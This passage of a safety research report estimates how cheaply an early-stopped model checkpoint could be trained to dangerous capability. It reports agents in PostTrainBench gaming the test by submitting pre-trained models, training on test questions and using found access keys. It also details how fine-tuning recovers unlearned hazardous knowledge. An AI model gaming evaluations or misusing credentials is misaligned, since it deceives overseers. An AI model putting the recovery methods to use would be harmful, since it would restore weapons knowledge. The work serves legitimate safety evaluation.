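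If a checkpoint has a useful habit like this, finishing its training may require neither correct answers nor a working grader. Nobody could have known which model families would respond this way without testing them. The result also casts some doubt on other experiments with Qwen models, including s1 and LIMO. Wu and colleagues later found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, could often complete the rest word for word, so it had probably seen many of the questions in training. Large gains on this benchmark from little training may reflect Qwen's pretraining data more than the effects of fine-tuning or RL in general.

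### Reinforcement learning on unfinished models

Most of these experiments used finished models, but *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* reports what happens when RL starts much earlier. Bansal, Mohri, Qin and two colleagues at Harvard pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL directly to intermediate checkpoints. After 4 billion tokens, 8% of the run, RL raised the model's score on grade-school word problems from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone did as well on a single attempt as fine-tuning followed by RL, although the model never saw a worked solution during RL.

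The early result depends on the random seed. On checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some seeds gave no improvement. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* reports the best of four seeds for these checkpoints, according to the researchers' companion post. Successful and unsuccessful runs earned nearly identical rewards in training and differed only on new problems. The best of four is a reasonable figure for safety purposes, since an attacker can also try four times. But if a developer runs this test only once and sees no gain, that is weak evidence that later training can't improve the checkpoint.

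RL also helped less on harder, competition-level problems, adding 5 to 10 points and never matching fine-tuning on worked solutions. A model four times as large scored higher, but RL improved it no more than it had improved the small one. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining made RL much more effective. This fits the results from *EvoLM*, where RL sometimes worsened a model that had no mathematics pretraining. The Harvard model's original data was already 20% mathematics, which helps explain why RL worked on it so early. An evaluator may learn more from a checkpoint's training data on a subject than from its size or how long it was trained.

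The same experiments bear on the dispute over what RL adds. RL raised both single-attempt scores and pass@32 when it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, but when it followed fine-tuning on the same questions, single-attempt scores rose and pass@32 slipped. The researchers conclude that the earlier fine-tuning causes this narrowing. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also saw narrowing in models that had gone straight from pretraining to RL. Many of those were Qwen models, though, and their pretraining may have included enough worked solutions to have the same effect as fine-tuning.

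Chess offers a cleaner test, since a program can check every move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then applied RL on chess puzzles, with a reward only if every move in the solution was right. Over the range they studied, success after RL followed a simple rule:

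R(C) = R_ref + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

C is the compute spent on RL, R_ref is the success rate at a chosen reference amount, C_ref, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A model's pretraining loss predicted R_ref very well, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Models that had seen more games in pretraining started RL from a higher level, and they also improved faster, since B rose with the number of pretraining tokens.

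Pretraining loss predicted scores after heavy RL more closely than it predicted scores before RL. A developer could therefore run RL on earlier checkpoints from the same run and extend the trend to forecast how a stopped checkpoint would score after RL. The rule worked well on runs that the researchers had left out of the fit. However, it holds only while scores are well below their maximum, and only among models that share a design and a kind of training data. Models trained on different data can have the same loss but differ in ability. The researchers found the same pattern in mathematics with 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model. Nobody has published such a test for a dangerous skill or at the scale of a leading model.

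Measurements other than loss may also predict how capable a model will be after RL. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) found that several measurements of a 7-billion-parameter chess-playing language model after fine-tuning, including how often it hallucinated, predicted its strength after RL. In the Harvard experiments, a base model's pass@k served the same purpose.

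Shen and colleagues also saw how RL changed the probability of each move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, and sometimes made a wrong move more likely instead.

Such a change can count as either sharpening or creation, depending on the length of the task. A move with a 4% chance is likely to turn up within a few dozen attempts. But if a puzzle needs five such moves in a row, the chance of solving it is 0.04⁵, or about one in ten million. No realistic number of attempts would reveal the ability. If RL raises the chance of each move to 80%, the model solves the puzzle about a third of the time. It could already make each move occasionally, but it effectively couldn't solve the puzzle before. This is another reason to score a checkpoint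 on the separate steps of a long task.

### How fast the cost of reinforcement learning rises

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that further gains from RL soon require far more compute. His main evidence is a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the model's AIME score from about 33% to 66%, or about 16 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. Letting the model think for longer when it answers produces the same improvement with only 100 times as much compute.

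In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord attributes this to how little information RL provides. He estimates that each token gives the model about 3 bits to learn from late in pretraining. A task graded as success or failure gives at most one bit, after the model has written 10,000 tokens or more, so pretraining provides at least 30,000 times as much information for the same amount of text. For the longest tasks of late 2025, which could take a million tokens, Ord puts the ratio at around a million. He adds that these figures compare upper limits and that one bit about success may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a web page. He suspects that RL therefore produces deep ability in a narrow area. That would not be very reassuring here, because an attacker may want only one narrow ability.

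Ord's figures come mainly from one company's models and one competition, and some of his reasoning is out of date. He assumed that progress from pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has since begun to fall quickly again. The chess results also suggest that RL helps more when pretraining is better, so a slope measured on o1 may not hold for a newer model.

Even if Ord is right about the slope, how much later training can add depends on how much RL the checkpoint has already had. He estimates that the RL behind the first reasoning models added only about 1% to the total cost of training. Those cheap gains are still available to a checkpoint saved at the end of mid-training, before any RL. A checkpoint halted late in a large RL run has used them up, and the next step could cost ten times as much as all the RL so far. Its owner might do better to spend on longer thinking, since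 Ord estimates that tripling the amount of thinking is worth as much as a tenfold increase in RL.

Setting the examples against the pretraining that came before them shows how widely the cost of completion can vary.

| Later training | Share of earlier pretraining compute | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in s1 | under 0.001% | AIME score rose from 27% to 50% |
| RL for the first reasoning models, as Ord estimates | about 1% | Models learned to reason at length |
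| Mid-training in *ZGCM-1* | 14% | MATH-500 score after short fine-tuning rose from 36% to 74% |
| Mathematics pretraining in *EvoLM* | 31% | Word-problem score after fine-tuning rose from 6% to 21% |

The two cheapest entries had strong pretrained models to work with. The two most expensive supplied knowledge and practice that the models had lacked.

### Agents that do the post-training

Until recently, post-training required skilled people as well as compute. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how far AI agents can replace those people. An agent receives one of four small base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters), one of seven target benchmarks, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. It has to find or write the training data, choose a method, run the training and submit a finished model without human help. The GPU time costs up to $30 for each pairing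 of model and benchmark.

The base models average 7.5% on the benchmarks, and the versions that their developers post-trained average 51.1%. In March 2026, the base models averaged 23.2% after the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had trained them. That is only about 5 points above the 18.1% they scored without training when the prompt included a few examples, so much of what the agents had taught was how to answer in the right format.

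Agents have improved a good deal since then. In August, Jack Clark reported in issue 468 of *Import AI*, his newsletter on AI research, that Locus, a system from the startup Intology, had reached 44.7% using Claude Opus 5. The same model scored 34.1% without Intology's software. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system that gives its agents a library of more than 300 research papers and has them change one part of the training at a time. With GLM-5.2, the system scored 39.0%, compared with 31.7% for the same model in an ordinary coding tool. Software can thus supply part of the know-how that an inexperienced user lacks. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes an attempt to build that know-how into the model itself by generating post-training tasks for agents to learn from.

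The averages conceal large differences between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | After training by *TrainExplorer* | Developer's own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools | 1.5% | 1.7% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 20.4% | 45.0% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Writing short programs | 12.8% | 31.5% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 22.6% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
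| AIME 2025 | 1.7% | 5.1% | 11.4% | 29.2% |

The agents beat the developers at calling tools, which mostly requires producing exact formats. On the AIME, they recovered much less of the developers' gain. The science questions are multiple-choice, and guessing would score 25%. Ten hours on one chip can evidently add a lot when the model nearly has the ability already, but much less when the task needs long reasoning.

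More compute narrows the gap. Clark reports that on a variant of the test that allowed more than 4,000 H100 hours, Locus scored 51.6% and beat Alibaba's post-trained version of Qwen3-1.7B. At the same rental prices, that much compute would cost $10,000 to $12,000. The comparison favors the agents because they can train a separate model for each benchmark, while a developer has to make one model good at everything. But someone who finished training a stolen checkpoint would have the same advantage, since they would care about one ability and could let the rest decline.

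Agents in *PostTrainBench* sometimes cheated by handing in downloaded models that the developers had already post-trained, training on the test questions, or using access keys they had found to generate training data with other companies' models. The benchmark gives such runs the base model's score, but a thief would have no reason to avoid using other companies' models this way. s1 also used a stronger model's solutions as training examples.

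These results overstate what an agent could do with a near-threshold checkpoint in two ways. First, every task in the benchmark comes with a program that scores the model, and the agent can use it to see whether its training is working. Many steps of a cyberattack can also be scored automatically, but in biology, where the outcome may depend on weeks of laboratory work, an agent would have much less feedback to train on. Second, the test models are tiny. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters won't fit on one chip, and training it takes a cluster that someone has to rent and keep running.

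## Telling removed knowledge from knowledge never learned

Most of the experiments that people cite to show how easily a dangerous ability comes back used unlearned models, which had the full ability before their developers tried to remove it. A model whose training stopped early, however, never finished learning whatever it still lacks. Models trained on filtered data are a closer match to an early-stopped model, at least for facts.

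### How unlearning works

A developer who uses unlearning chooses one set of text for the model to forget and another for it to keep. The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal result as the model the developer would have got by training from scratch without the unwanted text. Retraining costs far too much, so unlearning only approximates this result.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse and adjusts the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. On its own it soon damages everything else the model can do, so a common version minimizes

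L = L_forget + λ × L_retain

L_forget is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the unwanted text, L_retain is the ordinary prediction loss on the text to keep, and λ sets the balance between them. Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forgetting term so that the damage builds up much more slowly. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the network's internal activations toward a random direction when the model processes unwanted text and is meant to leave them unchanged on other text.

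Any of these methods can bring a test score down to about the level of guessing. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a stricter standard, under which a fact has been removed only if the weights would look the same had the fact been different. For example, if the founding date of the World Health Organization had been removed, nobody could tell from the weights whether it was 1948 or 1949.

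### Recovering facts without reteaching them

In 2024 several groups showed that unlearned models fall well short of this standard. Hu and colleagues recovered unlearned knowledge by fine-tuning with no more than 15 examples and eight training steps, according to a tally of such attacks in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026). *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that Łucki and colleagues restored most of the hazardous capabilities of a model unlearned with RMU by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject. Ten unrelated examples can't have taught the model the subject, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

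Other relearning tests are harder to interpret because they fine-tune on the forgotten material itself. A high score afterward may only mean that the model learned the material again. Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids this problem:

1. They collected facts that don't help anyone guess one another, and divided them into five groups of 157.
2. They applied unlearning to all five groups.
3. They fine-tuned the model on four groups (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth.

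Any recovery on the fifth group has to come from knowledge that survived the unlearning. The model was Llama 3 8B, an open-weight Meta model. The facts included dates of twentieth-century events and questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test that serves as a harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge. The measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

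For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested. The unlearned facts were still recoverable after much stronger unlearning, which cut performance on material the model was meant to retain to 25%.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates the result, because a model that guesses among four options gets 25% right. If the original model scores 60%, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 42%, and a rate of 88% means about 79% of the original model's accuracy above guessing came back. Deeb and Roger also report the best score from a range of learning rates. Even so, most of the knowledge clearly survived.

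Two smaller experiments in the same study are more relevant to a stopped run. Both used the birthdays of invented people, which a model can know only from being taught them. In one, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, fine-tuned it on some and tested it on others. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above guessing. In the other, they taught a model the birthdays until it scored 98%, then trained its later layers to hide them, which lowered the score to 35%. Fine-tuning on some of the hidden birthdays quickly raised the score on the rest to 83%. Similar fine-tuning was therefore much more effective when the model had previously learned the birthdays it was tested on.

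Unlearning can also remove knowledge rather than only hide it. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would fit the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. If so, tests that teach a model invented facts and then remove them make unlearning look more robust than it is. TOFU, a popular test, does this with made-up authors.

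### Why fine-tuning reverses unlearning

One explanation is that unlearning adds something that blocks the answer but leaves the knowledge in place. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scored each neuron's influence on the correct answer by multiplying its activation by how much a small change in that activation affects the answer's probability. A positive score means the neuron makes the answer more likely. After unlearning, most of the positive influence remained, but other neurons had acquired a strong negative influence that outweighed it. Later training can bring the answer back just by disturbing these neurons.

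Yang and colleagues unlearned facts about celebrities from 3-billion-parameter models, then retrained the models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested them on other forgotten facts. For the Llama model, this recovered 68% of the facts after unlearning with gradient ascent, 53% after RMU and 18% after NPO. Fine-tuning on 1,000 unrelated instruction examples recovered 14% to 33%, depending on the unlearning method. The test sets were probably small, since many of the percentages match simple fractions (68.42% is 13 out of 19), so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

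Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a geometric explanation. A network represents each token as a long list of numbers, and across many tokens these lists vary much more in some directions than in others. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly shifts the representations along the few directions with the most variation. Different texts share these directions, so retraining on one set of facts also undoes the shift for others, often by more than 90%. Using a linear approximation to training, they derive the share of the shift that retraining reverses:

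share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If an attack reverses 90% of the shift along one direction, it reverses only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Unlearning that acts on low-variance directions should therefore last longer.

### Whether newer methods resist

Xiao and colleagues tested this with Deeb and Roger's split, fine-tuning on 80% of the forgotten facts and testing on the rest. The table gives their results for the biology questions in WMDP. Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.0% on these questions and 65.1% on MMLU, a broad exam used to measure how much damage the unlearning did.

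| Unlearning method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking, with dominant directions filtered from each update | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| The same, with dominant directions also removed from the loss | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

MLP Breaking makes the outputs of certain layers on the unwanted text as different as possible from the originals. Most of the improvement in biology came from filtering the updates, which Sondej and Yang introduced in 2025. The step that Xiao and colleagues added made more difference on the cybersecurity questions, where it reduced the score after retraining from 37.2% to 31.6%, compared with an original score of 57.6%.

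A score of 26.4% is close to guessing, so the best combination left the model about as ignorant as one that had never learned the material, as far as this test can show. But the attack was short, and by the researchers' formula a longer one would recover more. They also argue, however, that changes along the low-variance directions tend to cancel out across examples, no matter how long the attack lasts.

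Other recent studies mostly show improvement. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses a comparison model that never trained on the forgotten data, as a test of removal requires. After unlearning a tenth of a dataset, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a tenth of the forgotten part and measured how easily they could draw out the answers. With their method for updating the weights, a model unlearned with NPO stayed close to the comparison model throughout. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that three passes of relearning raised an NPO-unlearned model's biology score from 26% to 51%, and that a new method prevented this recovery. In *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026), an extra training stage on a 3-billion-parameter model reduced but did not eliminate recovery after harmful and harmless fine-tuning.

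*BLADE* (2026) provides only weak evidence that its own method or a recent rival hides knowledge rather than removing it. Both methods did worse after the researchers fine-tuned the models on all of the forgotten data, but that much training would also teach the facts to a model that had never known them.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) reports strong resistance to fine-tuning, both on ten forgotten examples and on 1,000 examples of text the model was meant to keep. The work targeted toxic language in models of up to 2 billion parameters, and a tendency to produce toxic language is very different from knowledge of virology.

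A few examples undo the unlearning methods of 2024, but not every newer method. So far, researchers have tested the newer methods only against modest attacks, on models of roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters.

### Models that never saw the material

The largest open test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. A mid-training stage with extra scientific text made up the last 50 billion tokens.

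Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of the mid-training documents. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged mid-training documents and cleared about half. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

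The unfiltered model scored 43.0% on the WMDP biology questions, the strictly filtered model 35.4%, and the mildly filtered model 34.0%. These scores exclude questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a harder version, where models judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the strictly filtered one 24.4%, which is no better than guessing. Filtering did not noticeably reduce general ability.

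A filtered model might score badly only because it has had less practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on nearly 99,000 such questions from other subjects. The filtered and unfiltered models each gained about two points, so the gap between them probably came from a difference in knowledge.

They then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the withheld subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best available post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the post-training safeguards but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

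Nobody knows how much training would overcome the resistance, because the experiment ended at only 10,000 steps. At the speed of the original training run, 300 million tokens take about nine hours on one H100, which costs around $25. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more for very little money. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

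The filtered models also lost their resistance when the prompt included the missing text, and did well on questions about the withheld subject. Adding a post-training safeguard prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Filtering therefore protects mainly against people who don't have the information. When someone does have it, the model's general ability to understand a technical paper matters more than what it has memorized.

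The models were also weak. The unfiltered model scored 43.0% on the questions where Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.6%, so the filter had little knowledge to withhold. A more capable model might infer more from related subjects.

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reports that filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data lowered a model's score on related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the measured knowledge. The model was scored before any attempt at relearning, so the result doesn't show how much effort relearning would take.

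Researchers working with Anthropic have also tried confining unwanted knowledge to weights that a developer can delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) set aside some of a model's weights before training. Text labeled as covering the unwanted subject updated only those weights, which the researchers set to zero after training. They tested the method on a model trained on Wikipedia and far smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology as a harmless stand-in. Relearning biology took seven times as many steps as it did after RMU. The labeling can be imperfect, because unlabeled text on the subject also tends to affect mainly the designated weights.

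### When a model can infer what was withheld

Evo 2, an open-weight model from the Arc Institute, predicts DNA sequences in much the way a language model predicts text. Its developers kept viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data. In 2025, two groups tested whether fine-tuning could undo this exclusion.

Black, Hanke and colleagues, in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that fine-tuning improved the model's predictions for viruses of the excluded kind, including some absent from the fine-tuning data. On a harder test of biological function, the model did only modestly better than chance. Wei, Che and colleagues, in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge. They also used simple classifiers to detect relevant signals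 in the model's activations before any fine-tuning.

The missing knowledge was of a different kind from that in *Deep Ignorance*, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. An invented birthday can't be inferred from other birthdays, and many facts in a biology paper are nearly as arbitrary. But genomes share a great deal of structure, so a model trained on millions of other sequences already has much of what it needs to predict a new group. Predicting sequences better falls far short of designing a working virus, and neither team showed that fine-tuning restored that ability.

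### What a stopped run resembles

A stopped run is not quite a filtered model, because early stopping doesn't exclude any subject. If the training data are in random order and a run stops after a fraction f of them, the chance that it has missed all n documents containing a particular fact is

P(never seen) = (1 − f)ⁿ

A fact that appears in five documents has a 3% chance of being absent from the first half of a training run, and a fact that appears in only two has a 1% chance of being absent from the first 90%. Most of the facts that a late checkpoint fails to recall were therefore in the data it was trained on, but not often enough for it to learn them reliably. Developers often save technical text for mid-training, so a checkpoint from before that stage will have been trained on fewer of these facts.

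A model that has never seen a fact is comparable to one whose training data was filtered to exclude it, so someone has to supply the information. If the model has half learned the fact, teaching it the rest could take anywhere from the effort needed for a filtered model to the much smaller effort needed for an unlearned one. Relearning experiments don't settle how much effort it would take, because the models in them had learned the facts fully.

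Neither comparison works well for a skill such as carrying out a long plan. The skill isn't contained in a particular set of documents, so a developer can't filter it out cleanly. Deeb and Roger's test doesn't apply, as they acknowledge with the example of coding. Practice on some coding problems makes a model better at others, so a higher score on the others doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. The best evidence on skills comes from fine-tuning successive checkpoints of a run, as in *ZGCM-1*.

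| Case | What the model had learned | What was missing | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older unlearning, Deeb and Roger | The facts, in pretraining | Mostly access to them | 628 other facts | At least 88% of the original accuracy |
| Deliberately hidden birthdays, Deeb and Roger | The facts, in fine-tuning | Access to them | Other hidden birthdays | Score rose from 35% to 83% |
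| Strongest unlearning, Xiao and colleagues | The facts, in pretraining | Access, and perhaps the facts | 80% of the forgotten facts | Score rose from 22.8% to 26.4% |
| Birthdays never taught, Deeb and Roger | Nothing about them | The facts | Other birthdays | 31.2% at best |
| Filtered models, O’Brien and colleagues | General science | Most facts on one subject | 300 million tokens on the subject | Resisted to the end of the test |
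| Evo 2 | Related genomes | One broad group of viruses | Fine-tuning on that group | Partial recovery |
| Mathematics in *ZGCM-1* | General text | Knowledge and practice | 600 billion tokens of mid-training | Score after short fine-tuning rose from 36% to 74% |
| Long planning in a stopped run | Some of the separate steps | Reliability across steps | No direct test | Unknown |

The scores come from different tests and models, so the table can't show how much effort it would take to complete any particular checkpoint. It does suggest that an ability is easiest to recover when the model once had all of it. A safety case that used those recoveries to estimate the effort of completing a stopped run would probably make the run look more dangerous than it is. Basing the estimate on *Deep Ignorance* could make the run look safer than it is, because a late checkpoint has usually seen the material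 that O'Brien and colleagues withheld.

### A direct test of early stopping

An experiment could measure the difference with harmless subjects:

1. Train a model to completion, saving checkpoints along the way, and train another on the same data with one subject filtered out.
2. Apply unlearning to a copy of the finished model until it scores the same on that subject as one of the earlier checkpoints. Choose a checkpoint of the filtered model with a similar score.
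3. Fine-tune all three on some facts from the subject, in steadily larger amounts, and test them on unrelated facts from the same subject.
4. Repeat the exercise with a long task, such as a software project, and test on new projects. Filtering is unsuitable here, so the comparison would be between the stopped model and one whose skill the researchers had suppressed.

The models must start with matching scores, since otherwise one could finish ahead only because it began ahead. If the stopped checkpoint recovered as quickly as the unlearned model, a developer would have reason to guard it almost as closely as the finished one. If it improved as slowly as the filtered model, stopping would provide a real margin for factual knowledge. The researchers would also need to run several seeds and should lower the learning rate on the stopped checkpoint before testing it, so that they don't mistake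 the effects of unsettled weights for missing knowledge.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Sun and Dredze, *ZGCM-1* and the Harvard experiments with early RL all trained checkpoints from different points in a run, but none included unlearned or filtered models with matching scores. The part about facts would now take fairly little compute, because O'Brien and colleagues have released intermediate checkpoints for most of their filtered and unfiltered models, and one fine-tuning run of the length they used takes about nine GPU hours. The part about long tasks would require checkpoints from a far more capable model and enough compute to continue training them.

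## Testing a checkpoint and pricing the training that remains

Until somebody runs that comparison, the developer of a stopped model has to measure its own checkpoint. The most direct way is to train copies of it a little further and see how fast they improve:

1. Test the checkpoint as it stands, with good prompts and tools and without any training to refuse.
2. Finish the learning-rate decay and test again.
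3. Fine-tune copies on harmless stand-in tasks, with each budget about ten times the last.
4. Plot the score on new stand-in tasks against the budget.
5. Extend the curve to estimate the budget at which the score would reach the threshold.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for developers some way behind the leading companies. Under the template, a task counts as beyond a model only if the model still fails after the kind of effort an attacker with the weights could make, including fine-tuning. The developer also has to work out how scores change with training compute or elicitation effort.

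Suppose the stopped model has 500 billion parameters and is dense, meaning it uses every weight to process every token. Its developer planned 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining and stopped at 9 × 10²⁵, after 30 trillion tokens. Finishing the run would have taken another 6.7 trillion tokens.

### Testing the checkpoint as it stands

A low score on the first test may only mean that the model refused. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, says that refusals lowered scores on several biology tests. The company therefore took some results from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without safeguards, but even that version occasionally refused. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in Meta's cybersecurity tests, where models described as having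 no guardrails still turned down requests. Evaluators can catch refusals by reading the failed attempts.

A checkpoint from pretraining rarely refuses a test, but it often can't use the tools the test requires. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) found in *Before They Can Solve* that base models score close to zero when they have to repair real software as agents, because they can't reliably write the commands that run the tools. To get around this, they start with a successful attempt by a fully trained frontier model. They replay it, running the software's tests after every change to the code, until they find the step that fixed the problem. They then give the base model the record up to that point and let it write the next step.

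With 16 tries per problem, this method ranked ten public base models almost exactly as their post-trained versions rank on the full task (rank correlation 0.988). The method only ranks models, so an evaluator would need to compare the stopped checkpoint with base models whose later performance is known. The ten models came from several companies, and checkpoints from a single run may be harder to tell apart.

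Tests can also be too easy. The helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive. The targets of the simulated influence campaign were not human, and the test appeared saturated, meaning that scores had little room to rise. A sign of saturation is that models known to differ in ability all get similar high scores.

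Small differences between checkpoints may come from the test software. When Anthropic updated its version of a virology test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. A rise of 0.03 between two checkpoints would therefore be weak evidence of progress.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found that this awareness influenced a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its behavioral audits. Those audits examined the model's conduct, so the figure doesn't show how often models deliberately underperform on capability tests.

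The second test comes after the learning rate has been lowered. It requires a check of the training data used in that stage, because a higher score may come from better text that developers saved for it. Averaging recent checkpoints avoids this problem.

### Fine-tuning on harmless stand-ins

Training on the dangerous task would give the most direct answer, but it would also produce the model the developer stopped training to avoid. A stand-in task should require the same skills without the harmful result. Anthropic used one in its tests of Mythos 5.1, when five teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the teams with plant-disease specialists from those without, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion.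 The exercise also measured people working with a model, so a developer would need a version the model can attempt alone, many times.

A convincing stand-in test can still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can evade the screening of DNA orders, because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work biologically. In software, Yu and colleagues found that scores on HumanEval, a well-known test of writing short functions, had a rank correlation of −0.394 with how well the same ten models later did as coding agents. For RepoBench, which asks for code that fits into a larger project, the correlation was 0.830. An evaluator can check a stand-in the same way, by seeing whether it correctly ranks models whose real ability is already known.

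Fine-tuning also teaches things unrelated to the ability, such as the answer format and which answers are common. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a model that always gives the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%. Fine-tuning a much weaker model the same way shows roughly how much of the gain comes from such shortcuts.

Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model scores 12% on new stand-in tasks after 10 million tokens of fine-tuning, 22% after 100 million and 32% after 1 billion, and that the threshold corresponds to a score of 50%. If the score kept rising by 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, the model would reach the threshold at about 63 billion tokens. If the true slope were 12 points, it would get there at 32 billion, and if it were 8, at 178 billion. Because a two-point error in the slope can change the estimate by a factor of two or three, the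 developer should repeat the fine-tuning at each token count with different examples and seeds, and plan for the lowest plausible estimate.

The curve may instead flatten before it reaches the threshold, which would suggest that this kind of fine-tuning isn't enough. Reinforcement learning or more pretraining might still be enough, so each kind of training needs its own curve.

### How fine-tuning moves the point where an ability appears

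When every score is at chance, there is no trend to extrapolate, but fine-tuning can reveal one. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, using intermediate checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. With only a few examples in the prompt, the models performed at chance until their pretraining loss fell to a particular value, then improved steadily. After fine-tuning on the task, they began to improve at a higher loss, which occurs earlier in pretraining. More fine-tuning examples moved that point earlier still.

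The researchers describe a model's score with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is how fast the score rises after that. They found that E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They fit all the constants at once, using six to nine checkpoints per task and fine-tuning sets of many sizes, and give the smallest sets the most weight. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model will begin to improve without fine-tuning.

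To test the law, Snell and colleagues fitted it to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, all of which performed at or near chance, and used the two larger models to find where improvement actually began. They then withheld the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed.

| Task | Error in the predicted loss, using all small-model checkpoints | Furthest successful forecast |
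|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 0.064 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

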